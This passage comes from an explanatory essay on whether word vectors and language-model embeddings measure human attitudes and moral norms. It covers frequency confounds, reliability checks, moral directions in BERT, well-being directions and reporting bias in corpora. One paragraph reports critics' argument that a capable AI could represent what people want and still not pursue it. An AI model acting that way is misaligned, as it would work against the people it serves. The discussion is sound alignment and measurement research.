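- conformity: (10, −1.8)

Hedonism has a cosine of almost 1.00 with stimulation and 0.96 with conformity, so the contrast is barely visible. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), from each vector leaves only the second numbers, and hedonism's cosines become 1 with stimulation and −1 with conformity.

Subtracting the average from the vectors makes them add up to zero, so the dot products between different statements must add up to a negative number. Negative correlations are therefore not evidence by themselves. The pattern of which pairs are negative is evidence, and it matched human answers well. Across the 171 pairs of 19 values, the similarities from the best model correlated at 0.74 with correlations from human answers pooled over 49 countries, accounting for 55 percent of the variation. The values formed a circle when the researchers plotted them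 on a plane, with concern for others roughly opposite power. Statements about the same value were also slightly more consistent with one another in the vectors than in people's answers (0.77 against 0.70 on a standard index).

The vectors measure how similar statements are in meaning, and these results compare that similarity with human correlations, which show what priorities occur together in the same people. The overlap suggests that people who care about one thing tend to care about things that mean something similar. But the comparison, like Coelho and colleagues' studies of meaning, does not measure how strongly anyone endorses a value. The 45 percent of variation that the vectors leave unexplained may include cases in which people's priorities do not follow similarity in meaning, although Pellert and colleagues note that it could also come from noisy survey answers or biased training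 text.

The models' training data may also have included the questionnaire, which is freely available online, and the theory behind it. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they gave the models no information about what they were trying to reconstruct. But the models could have learned it in training if the text discussed the statements under the headings of Schwartz's theory. A newly written questionnaire would be a cleaner test. The team also applied the subtraction to three personality questionnaires, but reports only that it widened the range of correlations, which does not show that the correlations matched people's answers.

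### How words feel in three languages

Another way to get closer to attitudes is to derive the direction from people's ratings instead of seed words. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) does this with existing lists of 13,915 English words, 4,905 Polish words and 1,031 French words. People had rated the words for pleasantness, for how arousing they are and, in two of the languages, for how much control they convey.

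The simplest version of the method weights each word's vector by how far its rating is above or below the average, then adds up the weighted vectors to get a direction that runs from unpleasant words to pleasant ones. When the team tested such directions on words left out of the fitting, predicted and actual pleasantness correlated at 0.77 in English and 0.81 in Polish, much higher than Joseph and Morgan's average. The newer method has an advantage in this comparison, though, because it learns from thousands of ratings and because pleasantness varies far more across a general vocabulary, which includes both "murder" and "holiday", than across a list of identities.

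To compare languages, the researchers used word vectors that others had aligned so that a word and its translation lie close together. The English and Polish directions had cosines of about 0.88 for pleasantness, 0.8 for arousal and 0.7 for control. French was somewhat further from both languages. Pleasantness seems largely shared. Among the words that separated the languages most, the Polish arousal direction leaned towards words about killing and illness, and the English one towards decoration and leisure. The Polish control direction leaned towards monarchs and warlords, and the English one towards kitchens and paperwork.

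These contrasts between languages don't necessarily reflect national character. The same procedure also produced clusters of towns around Kraków, American counties and Québécois surnames. One of the groups that set English apart on pleasantness contains "unblock" and "indeffed", which are Wikipedia administrators' jargon, and "muzemike", the user name of one administrator. Sikora and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses for proper cross-cultural studies to test, and warn that differences in word lists, corpora and alignment could produce the same contrasts.

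Of the two newer studies, this one more plausibly measures an attitude, because its direction comes from what people reported feeling about words. But the attitude is narrow, since it concerns pleasantness rather than approval. The method also works by extending existing ratings to new words, so it cannot discover what a population feels from text alone.

### When a score measures how rare a name is

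All these tests measure how well scores agree with people's answers, but scores can agree for the wrong reason. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) show how in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. To find out whether a region's language reflects its inhabitants' racial attitudes, they collected 1.12 billion Twitter posts from 214 US metropolitan areas.

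Most areas had too few posts to train good vectors from scratch, so the team trained one model on a mixture of posts from all areas, then continued training it separately for each area on 500,000 of that area's posts. They ran the Word Embedding Association Test on each area's vectors with the usual names. A higher score means more bias against the African American names. They repeated the whole procedure five times and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance.

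The scores correlated with all five outside measures of racial bias and segregation, and the correlations remained after adding standard social science controls such as poverty, education, population density and region. The table shows the change in each measure, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation change in the vector score.

| Controlled for | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
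|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Usual controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Something is wrong even in the first row. Three of the five relationships are negative, so places with more racial resentment seem to write about Black people more favourably. The last row suggests the reason. The researchers controlled for a single quantity, the proportion of all the test's name occurrences in an area that were African American names, and no statistically significant relationship remained. (For segregation the evidence is weaker, because the estimate is no smaller than with the usual controls and has merely stopped being significant.)

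People use positive words more often than negative ones, so rare words are more often unpleasant. Programs such as word2vec tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. African American names are rarer on Twitter in areas where few Black people live, so in those areas the names sit closer to unpleasant words, and the test counts this as prejudice.

A simplified model makes this exact. Suppose every vector contains, besides its meaning, an amount *F* of a shared frequency component, which is high for common words and low for rare ones. The dot product of two words then includes the product of their two amounts. When the test subtracts its averages, the following term is left over:

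(F_white names − F_Black names) × (F_pleasant − F_unpleasant)

Suppose the second bracket is 0.2 in every city. The first bracket might be 0.1 in a city where the two sets of names are almost equally common, which adds 0.02 to the score, and 0.4 in a city where African American names are rare, which adds 0.08. The second city looks more prejudiced even if its inhabitants write about everyone in the same way. The term is zero if either bracket is zero, so balancing one of the two pairs of lists is enough to remove it.

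The share of Black residents in turn varies with the outside measures, so a count of names could be mistaken for a measure of attitudes. The result also casts some doubt on the effect of 1.41 that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found for names in web text. They left out the rarest names, but the rest may not have been equally common, and van Loon and colleagues cite later work by Wolfe and Caliskan in which scores for minority names depended strongly on their frequency.

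### Frequency without meaning

Word vectors put common words close together even when the words have nothing in common but their frequency. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* by randomly shuffling all the words of the English Wikipedia. Every word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no pair of words should have ended up closer than any other. Vectors trained on the shuffled text still put common words close together. This happened with word2vec's skip-gram version, GloVe and FastText, in all 78 combinations of settings that the team tried.

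The researchers then measured how much damage this does. In the original Wikipedia, "he" occurs about 12 million times and "she" about 3.5 million times. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until about a million occurrences were left, then a hundred thousand, then ten thousand, while "she" stayed nearly constant. At each stage they trained new vectors and scored more than 4,000 words by how much closer each lay to "she" than to "he". Because they chose the sentences at random, the remaining text used "he" in the same ways as before, so a sound measure should have hardly changed.

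With GloVe, as "he" became rarer, common words moved towards "she" and rare words moved towards "he". When "he" was rarest, "war" and "battle" scored as more feminine than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more masculine than "wrestler". With FastText, every word eventually scored as feminine. Skip-gram was the most robust, with a clear effect only for very common words. The results were similar for ethnicity, measured with "african" and "european", and for affluence, measured with "rich" and "poor".

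The experiment cut a pronoun to less than a thousandth of its frequency, and few real studies use seed words that unequal. It shows that the distortion can reverse an ordering, but it doesn't measure the size of the error in a typical study. The risk is greatest where word frequencies change along with the thing being studied, as they do across regions and decades.

Word frequency is especially likely to distort a direction for approval. Positive words are generally more common than negative ones, so a direction from "bad" to "good" probably also runs from rare to common. A small religion or an unfamiliar custom could then score as slightly bad because people seldom write about it.

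Plisiecki (2026) points out in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that developers design and evaluate vectors mainly for prediction and search, and that a vector can work well for those purposes and still be a poor scientific instrument. For example, information about how common a word is helps a program predict words, but it distorts the result when a researcher reads it as an attitude.

### Three kinds of reliability

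A measure can also fail by giving different results when it is repeated on the same thing. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) used three checks from psychology in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They trained word vectors on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums, one for science questions and one for history questions.

Test-retest reliability means that a repeated measurement gives the same result. Training starts from random numbers, so the team trained 32 models for each combination of corpus and program, changing only the random start. Most gender scores were acceptably stable, but those for rare words were less so. Clearly unreliable words made up 0.1 percent of the full Wikipedia vocabulary, compared with 0.01 percent of 10,000 common words.

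Internal consistency means that items meant to capture the same thing agree. The team's 23 word pairs for gender mostly agreed, as did most sets of words for a topic, but this depended on the corpus. Eight words for mathematics gave consistent gender scores in the science forum but not in the history forum. Seed words validated on one corpus may therefore not work on another.

The third check, inter-rater consistency, normally measures whether two judges agree. Du and colleagues treated three scoring formulas as the judges. One takes the difference between two cosines. Another projects the word onto the direction without first rescaling the word's vector. The third counts how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean towards each gender. Agreement was generally low, and the choice of training program explained 43 percent of the variation in it. Ordinary correlations between the formulas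 were much higher, from 0.84 to 0.92. Both can be true because the team's index also falls when two formulas put words in the same order but spread them out differently. It is therefore safer to use the formulas to rank words than to claim how large a bias is.

This also explains why Joseph and Morgan found that the formula hardly matters. They measured how well each formula's results correlate with survey results, and correlation ignores differences of scale.

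Testing reliability in this sense does little to detect the error that van Loon and colleagues found. A frequency effect recurs whenever a researcher retrains the vectors, so it would look like excellent test-retest reliability. Du and colleagues state that they did not examine validity.

### Seed words and lopsided directions

The seed words define what a direction measures, so several researchers have tried to test them before use. In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues generate artificial documents whose vocabulary shifts step by step along a relation, then use them to calculate a reliability coefficient for the seed list. The coefficient works for any kind of relation. It needs no survey, but for that reason it cannot show whether people understand the relation as the researcher intends.

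*Anchoring race* (2026) tests ways of building a direction for race in vectors from Google News, South African news and Wikipedia, and also compares the results with human ratings. First names worked well, but the results depended on which names were used. Contrasting sub-Saharan African names with European names gave more stable directions than the other categories did, and these directions also correlated most strongly with the human ratings. American names carried over less well from one corpus to another. The poor results for race in the earlier studies may therefore be partly due to their seed words as well as to a lack of spread. However, the frequency problem also applies to names, so anyone who uses them should also count how often they occur.

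A direction can be lopsided even when its seed words are well chosen. A word's projection is its similarity to one end minus its similarity to the other, so the score does not show which end produced it. Suppose one word has a cosine of 0.30 with the seed words for "good" and 0.10 with those for "bad", and another has 0.05 and −0.15. Both score 0.20, but the first is close to the "good" words, while the second is merely far from the "bad" ones. One end may also be noisier than the other. "Right" can mean the opposite of "left" or a legal entitlement as well as the opposite of "wrong", while "wrong" has fewer competing senses. Valentini and colleagues changed scores drastically by altering just one end.

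Researchers can detect this by reporting the similarity to each end before subtracting one from the other. The separate figures are useful only for diagnosis, because Grand and colleagues found that directions defined by a single end barely correlate with people's ratings.

### How far the remedies go

The easiest remedy for the frequency problem is to count how often the test words occur and include the counts in the statistical analysis, which is also how van Loon and colleagues found the problem. This worked because they knew what to look for. As they point out, an extensive set of ordinary controls had failed to reveal the problem, so such controls would probably also miss other artefacts that nobody has identified yet. They also recommend training methods that keep frequency out of the vectors, but did not try these on their own data.

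Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing seed words with similar frequencies at both ends, which removes the systematic effect on the sign of a score. If no such words exist, a researcher can duplicate documents until the two ends are balanced. This is practical for a single pair, but balancing every word at once becomes difficult with the ten or more pairs that Kozlowski and colleagues needed for a good direction.

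Averaging over several models reduces chance variation in the measurements, but it cannot remove an error that all the models share. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) recommend never relying on a single set of vectors and instead averaging over models trained on different random samples of the corpus, especially when the corpus is small. *Tracing Bias to Its Sources* (2026) follows this practice with ten models, each trained on 3,900 of some 27,000 South African news articles about Covid vaccination. Its measure of the link between race and socioeconomic status correlated strongly with the judgements of South Africans. This is a good result for a small, specialised corpus, and on a dimension where other studies had poor results.

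Fitting a direction to human ratings avoids the need to choose seed words, but researchers still have to make other choices, such as how many dimensions of the vectors to use. With enough freedom in these choices, they can find a direction for nearly anything. *Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD* (2026) limits this freedom by trying a range of settings and choosing among them by a fixed procedure. It tests the method on short posts about artificial intelligence by people who had also filled in a questionnaire on narcissism. The method found a stable direction for one trait, the wish for admiration, running from optimistic posts to distrustful ones. It found none for the other trait, rivalry, which makes the method more trustworthy than one that always finds a direction.

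*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review for social psychologists, takes a more favourable view of the approach. It concludes that word vectors give valid and reliable estimates of bias and can pick up biases that people do not state openly. Surveys support this for familiar biases, such as those about gender and occupation. The claim about unstated biases is harder to accept, because surveys cannot check a score for a bias that people do not report, and an effect of word frequency can look just like a hidden prejudice. Van Loon and colleagues' scores agreed with a measure of implicit bias, but the agreement disappeared once name frequency was controlled for.

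## Is there a direction for right and wrong?

Word vectors place "nurse" near "she" because writers often use the two words together. Writers also condemn murder and praise generosity, so their text might preserve norms about actions as well as stereotypes about people. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt began testing this in 2019. Within a few years they reported that a language model contains a single "moral direction" along which almost any phrase can be scored.

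### Scoring answers to "Should I?"

In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) scored about 20,000 verbs in the Google News vectors with the formula of the Word Embedding Association Test. Each score measured how much closer the verb lay to a list of positive words than to a list of negative ones. They called the 50 highest-scoring verbs "Dos" and the 50 lowest "Don'ts". The Dos include "smile", "thank" and "hug", and the Don'ts include "murder", "slander" and "poison".

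A bare verb leaves out most of what makes an action right or wrong, so the team then turned to whole sentences. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that converts a sentence into a single vector. For each verb they embedded a question and two opposite answers, then computed

score = cos("Yes, I should", "Should I murder?") − cos("No, I should not", "Should I murder?")

If the cosines were 0.40 and 0.55, for example, the score would be −0.15, which counts against murder. They repeated this with ten question forms, such as "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?", and averaged the results because a single form can give an odd result.

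The Dos averaged −0.007 and the Don'ts −0.369. Across all 100 verbs, the scores correlated at 0.73 with those from the word vectors. No people rated the verbs in this comparison, so it shows only that the two methods agree. It also gives little evidence that they order the verbs similarly within each group. The verbs come from the two extremes of a long list, and the published averages imply that recording only whether each verb is a Do or a Don't would already give a correlation of about 0.72.

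In *The Moral Choice Machine*, a longer version of the study, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) tested actions with some context. "Kill time" scored well above "kill people", as one would hope, but "eat animal products" scored below "kill people", and "torture prisoners" scored slightly above zero. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) had already replaced the encoder with BERT, an early language model that reads a whole sentence at once, and argued that it gave a more accurate picture of moral values.

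### Principal component analysis

The question-and-answer method needs a suitable pair of answers for every question. A direction is more convenient, because a researcher can project any phrase onto it. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues looked for such a direction in BERT in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

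They chose 64 verbs, put each into the ten question forms, and averaged the vectors that a sentence version of BERT produced for each verb. This gave 64 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They then applied *principal component analysis*, a standard method for finding the directions along which points vary most. If the points form a rugby-ball shape, the first principal component is the ball's long axis. The second is the direction at right angles to the first along which the points vary most, and so on.

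In symbols, after subtracting the average from every point, the first component is the vector **m** of length one that makes this sum as large as possible:

(m · x₁)² + (m · x₂)² + … + (m · xₙ)²

Here is an invented example with four verbs and two dimensions:

- hug: (4, 3)
- kill: (−4, −3)
- go: (−1.2, 1.6)
- talk: (1.2, −1.6)

The long axis, which is the first component, runs along (0.8, 0.6). "Hug" scores 5 on this axis, "kill" scores −5, and "go" and "talk" score 0. The squares of these scores add up to 50. On the axis at right angles to it, "go" scores 2 and "talk" scores −2, and the squares add up to 8. The first component therefore explains 50/58, or 86 percent, of the variance, which is the total squared spread of the points.

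This calculation finds the direction along which the researcher's chosen points differ most, whether or not that difference is moral. It doesn't indicate which end is good. Given a list of verbs for cooking and travel, it might find a direction that separates the two.

BERT's first component explained 25.64 percent of the variance, which Schramowski and colleagues incorrectly describe as the majority. Their better argument is that the second and third components had almost no correlation with people's moral judgements (0.03 and −0.01), so any moral information in these three components was in the first. The result was less clear for the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose first component explained 12.11 percent of the variance and whose second explained 7.86 percent.

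### How the scores compare with people's answers

To test the direction, Schramowski and colleagues wrote 117 questions such as "Should I kill time?". Twenty-three used a bare verb, 82 added some context, and 12 used "be", "become" or "have". Two groups answered yes or no to each question: 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 people from ten countries on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform. The largest groups of Mechanical Turk participants came from Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States.

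Human scores ranged from −1, for an action that everyone rejected, to 1, for one that everyone accepted. The researchers rescaled the projections so that "killing people" scored −1. The projections correlated with the human scores at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group, which means they account for a little over 60 percent of the variation in those scores.

These are high figures for a direction that nobody had fitted to the answers. The individual scores are more mixed:

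| Action | BERT's direction | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

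The direction separates the two senses of "killing", which a fixed word vector cannot do, but it gives eating meat almost the same score as stealing money. The students were evenly split on eating meat, and most of the online group approved of it. Adding "old people" to "helping" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, although both groups approved of helping old people at least as much as helping in general. The correlation can be high despite such errors when many of the questions have obvious answers, like those about murder and greetings.

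The human scores record how many people said yes, so a minor wrong and a terrible one get the same score if everyone rejects both. The two groups also disagreed about meat and guns, so no single score could have matched both groups on those questions.

Schramowski and colleagues also tested the direction on ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short examples that Hendrycks and colleagues had published to test what language models know about morality. The examples cover justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality, and English-speaking online workers labeled them. Schramowski's team used 966 pairs of sentences from the commonsense part, and none of the dataset's training examples. In one pair, someone shoots at a paper target 100 feet away in one sentence and at a person standing there in the other. The direction scored the acceptable sentence higher in 84.16 percent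 of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Where the verbs came from

The choice of the 64 verbs strongly influenced the result. The researchers took the positive and negative verbs from the earlier lists of Dos and Don'ts, then added neutral ones such as "go" and "talk". This selection made the contrast they were looking for the largest one among the verbs.

They also repeated the analysis on three random sets of 64 verbs, drawn from the 1,000 most common in English. The resulting directions correlated with the students' answers at 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. In each set, the first component explained only about 15 percent of the variance.

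The moderate correlations in two of the three sets suggest that approval, or something close to it, is often a large source of variation even among ordinary verbs, at least in questions about what one should do. The third set shows that this is not always so. Three sets are too few to estimate how often the method would fail, and without survey answers a researcher could not tell a good set from a useless one.

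In a separate check that looks more favourable, the researchers built a second direction from new Dos and Don'ts, and its scores correlated at 0.92 with the original's. This is good evidence of reliability, because the result does not depend on a few particular verbs. It is weaker evidence of validity, because both sets of verbs came from the same selection procedure and would share any flaw in it.

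### Moral or merely pleasant?

The selection procedure did have a flaw. Jentzsch and colleagues had chosen the Dos and Don'ts by their closeness to lists of positive and negative words from psychological tests of association, and the negative list mixes misfortunes with wrongs, as the Word Embedding Association Test does. Schramowski and colleagues show in the 2020 study that the positive list contains "rainbow", "vacation", "diamond" and "sunrise" as well as "honest" and "loyal". The negative list contains "cancer", "accident", "poverty" and "vomit" as well as "murder" and "abuse".

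The resulting verbs reflect this mixture. The Dos include "brunch", "picnic", "sightsee" and "snuggle", which are pleasant but not particularly moral, and the Don'ts include "rot" and "suppurate". The researchers checked the lists against a dictionary that rates how positive words are on a scale from −5 to 5. Among the verbs it covers, the Dos averaged 2.34 and the Don'ts −2.37. This shows only that the lists separate positive words from negative ones, though the researchers took it as confirmation.

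They also found that adding cheerful words could turn a negative moral score positive. With the question-and-answer method, "harm people" scored −0.058, "harm good people" scored −0.035, and "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019. The score should not have risen, because harming nicer people is no better. This test used the Universal Sentence Encoder rather than BERT, but the verbs used to derive BERT's moral direction came from the same line of research.

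A correlation of 0.78 with moral judgements does not settle the matter, because people mostly disapprove of unpleasant actions. One could ask a sample of people how pleasant each of the 117 actions is, then calculate how well the direction predicts moral judgements once pleasantness is held constant. With D for the direction's score, M for the moral judgement and P for pleasantness, this partial correlation is

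r(D, M | P) = [r(D, M) − r(D, P) × r(M, P)] / √[(1 − r(D, P)²) × (1 − r(M, P)²)]

Suppose pleasantness correlated at 0.80 with the moral judgements and at 0.95 with the direction. The partial correlation would be

(0.78 − 0.76) / √(0.0975 × 0.36) ≈ 0.11

and the direction would contain almost no moral information of its own. If pleasantness correlated with the direction at only 0.60, the result would be about 0.63, and most of the agreement would concern something else. All three correlations for pleasantness are invented. Schramowski and colleagues compared the direction only with yes-or-no moral answers, which are consistent with either case.

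The sentence pairs from ETHICS have the same problem. Shooting a person is both more wrong and more unpleasant than shooting a paper target. In another pair, someone hides either during a game or from a partner they have cheated on, and the acceptable version is again the more pleasant one. A better test would include actions that are unpleasant but right, such as telling a friend the truth about their drinking, and actions that are pleasant but wrong, such as enjoying a holiday on stolen money.

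Pleasantness doesn't explain every score, though. Most people enjoy eating, yet "eating" scored 0.1 and "eating meat" scored −0.6. "Eating meat" may score low because writers seldom ask whether one should eat meat unless they have doubts about it, so the question appears mostly in critical texts. In that case the score would reflect what people argue about in print, which is a different error from confusing wrong with unpleasant.

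### Using the direction as a filter

Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to control another model, GPT-2, which writes text one word at a time. At each step they took the most likely next words, scored the whole text so far with each candidate added, and removed those that brought the score below a threshold. They always kept at least five candidates so the text could continue.

They tested the filter on 100,000 openings, some of which tended to lead to abusive text. Without the filter, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 71 percent of the toxic openings. With the threshold at zero, that fell to 31 percent, and for harmless openings it fell from 29 to 7 percent. The filter did better than the existing methods they compared it with.

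The filter was useful, but its success is weak evidence that the direction is moral. The automatic tool that judged toxicity defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. A direction for pleasantness should do well on that test too. With a stricter threshold, GPT-2 completed "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an" with "angel in my life". That is nicer than the insults it produced without the filter, but not clearly more ethical.

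### A direction for well-being

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), Freire, Tan and Emmons of FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, deliberately looked for pleasantness. They used the part of ETHICS on utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. That part contains about 23,000 pairs of scenarios, and online workers judged which scenario in each pair a typical person from the United States would find more pleasant. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush, and its bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums.

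The researchers embedded the scenarios, found the first principal component, and used labelled examples only to learn which end was pleasant and where to put the cutoff. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this single direction picked the correct scenario in 73.7 percent of the test pairs. BERT-large had reached 74.6 percent after further training on the dataset's labelled examples. Freire and colleagues concluded that models develop a representation of human well-being just from learning to predict text.

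The comparison is less impressive in the later technical report, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024). The best setting reached 73.9 percent, but the first component of each model family averaged only about 53 to 63 percent across prompts and model sizes, not far above guessing. With 300 components, the averages rose to between 73 and 80 percent. The models therefore contained the information, but it usually did not lie along the direction of greatest spread.

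When the researchers used 300 components, larger models never did worse than smaller ones of the same family, but they sometimes did with only the first component. A better model may thus contain more information about well-being and still give a worse reading on a single direction. The researchers also point out that the choice of scenarios itself provides some guidance, because the dataset's makers built it to isolate differences in pleasantness. The Darmstadt researchers' choice of verbs had much the same effect on their direction.

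Critics objected that this test set has little to do with human values. They argued that its answers follow a very simple moral theory, so finding a matching direction is no more surprising than finding one for how much an object resembles a chair. Some added that knowledge was never the main problem in alignment, since a very capable system could represent exactly what people want and still not pursue it. The researchers replied that they were treating the question empirically. The largest models had generally done best, and the researchers wanted to find out whether such knowledge would become robust enough for a system to optimise. They stopped working on the project after OpenAI released GPT-4, which made the improvement with scale more obvious.

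The critics are right about the test set, since preferring soft bristles to sore gums involves no promises, fairness or conflict between people. The technical report itself concedes that the dataset gives a narrow, crowdsourced view of ethics. But the reply does support the more modest claim that text-trained models represent how pleasant an everyday event is. The result also makes the pleasantness problem in the Darmstadt work more serious, because it shows that a model's leading direction can track pleasantness quite well when the examples differ mainly in pleasantness.

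### Later tests

These studies are now mainly of historical interest. BERT dates from 2018, and researchers have since computed moral directions in other languages and in much larger models. Some have begun to test whether such directions can distinguish moral goodness from other kinds of goodness.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) compared moral goodness with good grammar and economic value. For the grammar comparison, they wrote 68 sentences about actions ranging from very wrong to very good, and added a varying number of grammatical mistakes. For example, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" appears in a correct version and in several garbled ones. People judged the two qualities separately, and their ratings for morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05.

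The researchers then built directions from contrasting phrases, such as "ethical" and "unethical" or "well written" and "poorly written", in a newer OpenAI embedding model. Scores on the moral direction correlated at 0.82 with people's moral ratings and at −0.01 with their grammar ratings. Scores on the grammar direction correlated at only 0.14 with the grammar ratings but at 0.68 with the moral ones, so it mostly measured morality. In a Google embedding model, even the moral direction separated morality from grammar less well, with correlations of 0.53 for morality and 0.33 for grammar.

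The result from the OpenAI model gives some support to the idea of a moral direction, especially as donating a kidney is admirable without being pleasant. But the sentence also contains the positive words "donated" and "save", and Cho and colleagues did not test pleasantness separately. Their grammar results show that a researcher can choose sensible words for both ends of a direction and still measure a kind of good other than the one intended.

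Some models showed the same confusion in their answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave a grammar rating of −3.77, on a scale from −10 to 10, to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o mini kept morality and grammar about as separate as people did. Cho and colleagues also found the overlap in the open models' internal representations. Removing the moral direction while the model ran corrected the other ratings. This suggests that the direction affected the answers, which the earlier correlations with human judgements could not show.

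## Whose norms does the text record?

The low score that BERT's moral direction gave to eating meat may reflect who writes about the subject more than what most people think of it. A language model learns from text, so any values read from it depend on who writes, what they think is worth writing, and which of their pages end up in the corpus.

### A minority that writes most of the text

Suppose 90 people in a town of 100 accept a practice, and each writes one sentence about it. The other ten reject it and write twenty sentences each. Of the town's 290 sentences, 200 (69 percent) reject a practice that 90 percent of its people accept.

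Let p be the share of people who reject the practice, r the number of sentences each of them writes, and a the number that each of the others writes. The share of sentences that reject the practice is

p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × a] = 2 / (2 + 0.9) = 0.69

The formula does not include the number of inhabitants, so a city of a million people with the same habits would produce 2.9 million sentences, and 69 percent of them would still reject the practice. Collecting more text only makes the researcher more certain of the wrong answer, because the margin of error narrows from about 5 percentage points for a random sample of 290 sentences to about half a point for 29,000.

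Online writing can be about this lopsided. ScienceBlog describes research by Lee and colleagues on Reddit, where the 3 percent of accounts that post toxic comments produced about a third of all content, roughly 16 times as much per account as everyone else. Participants estimated that share of content fairly well but thought 38 percent of accounts were responsible for it. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) reports a similar pattern for political content, most of which comes from a tiny minority of very active users.

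The people who stay silent also differ from those who write. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes a four-week experiment with 520 people in six Reddit forums. Those who found the discussion toxic or disrespectful were more likely to say nothing, and those who commented most tended to be men with a strong interest in politics. Paying people got more of them to comment but only moderately reduced the inequality in participation.

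### What people leave out

Even if everyone wrote equally often, people would still write about some things more than others. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times. "Was late" occurred 15 times as often as "was on time".

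Writers tend to leave out what readers can supply for themselves, such as the fact that people breathe. They also choose subjects that interest people. The United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

These habits also affect which norms appear in text. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to push a stranger down the stairs, but people rarely write this down. They write about a norm when someone has broken or disputed it. Counting explicit statements would therefore understate the norms people share most firmly and overstate the ones they argue about.

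Text can still imply some of what people leave out. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "she didn't even thank him" implies that people expect thanks. A model can learn from such sentences, so its representations may contain a norm that hardly anyone states. But such sentences give little information about how many people hold the norm.

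The clearest evidence that more text of the same kind doesn't remove reporting bias comes from models trained on captioned images. Captions seldom mention how many objects there are or which is on the left, because anyone looking at the picture can see that. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION, a web-scale collection, actually describe a spatial relation. Larger datasets, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not give models the missing skills. But when annotators were given more specific instructions for the same pictures, they mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often.

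*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a social bias. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion examples improved accuracy in smaller languages but did not weaken the association between gender and occupation. Both studies concern images, but the cause is how people write, so the results should also apply to ordinary text. For norms, the equivalent of a better instruction is a survey that asks people about things they would not bring up themselves.

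### What ends up in the corpus

Most large training corpora start from Common Crawl, a foundation that has regularly scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes the results. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares the languages of Common Crawl's pages with the languages people speak. The last column below divides the first figure by the second.

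| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Per speaker, Japanese has about 20 times as many pages as Arabic. Part of the skew may come from the crawler. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English makes up only about 20 percent of all web pages and Chinese 19 percent. Such estimates depend heavily on the method. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5 percent in August 2026, but it counts websites instead of pages.

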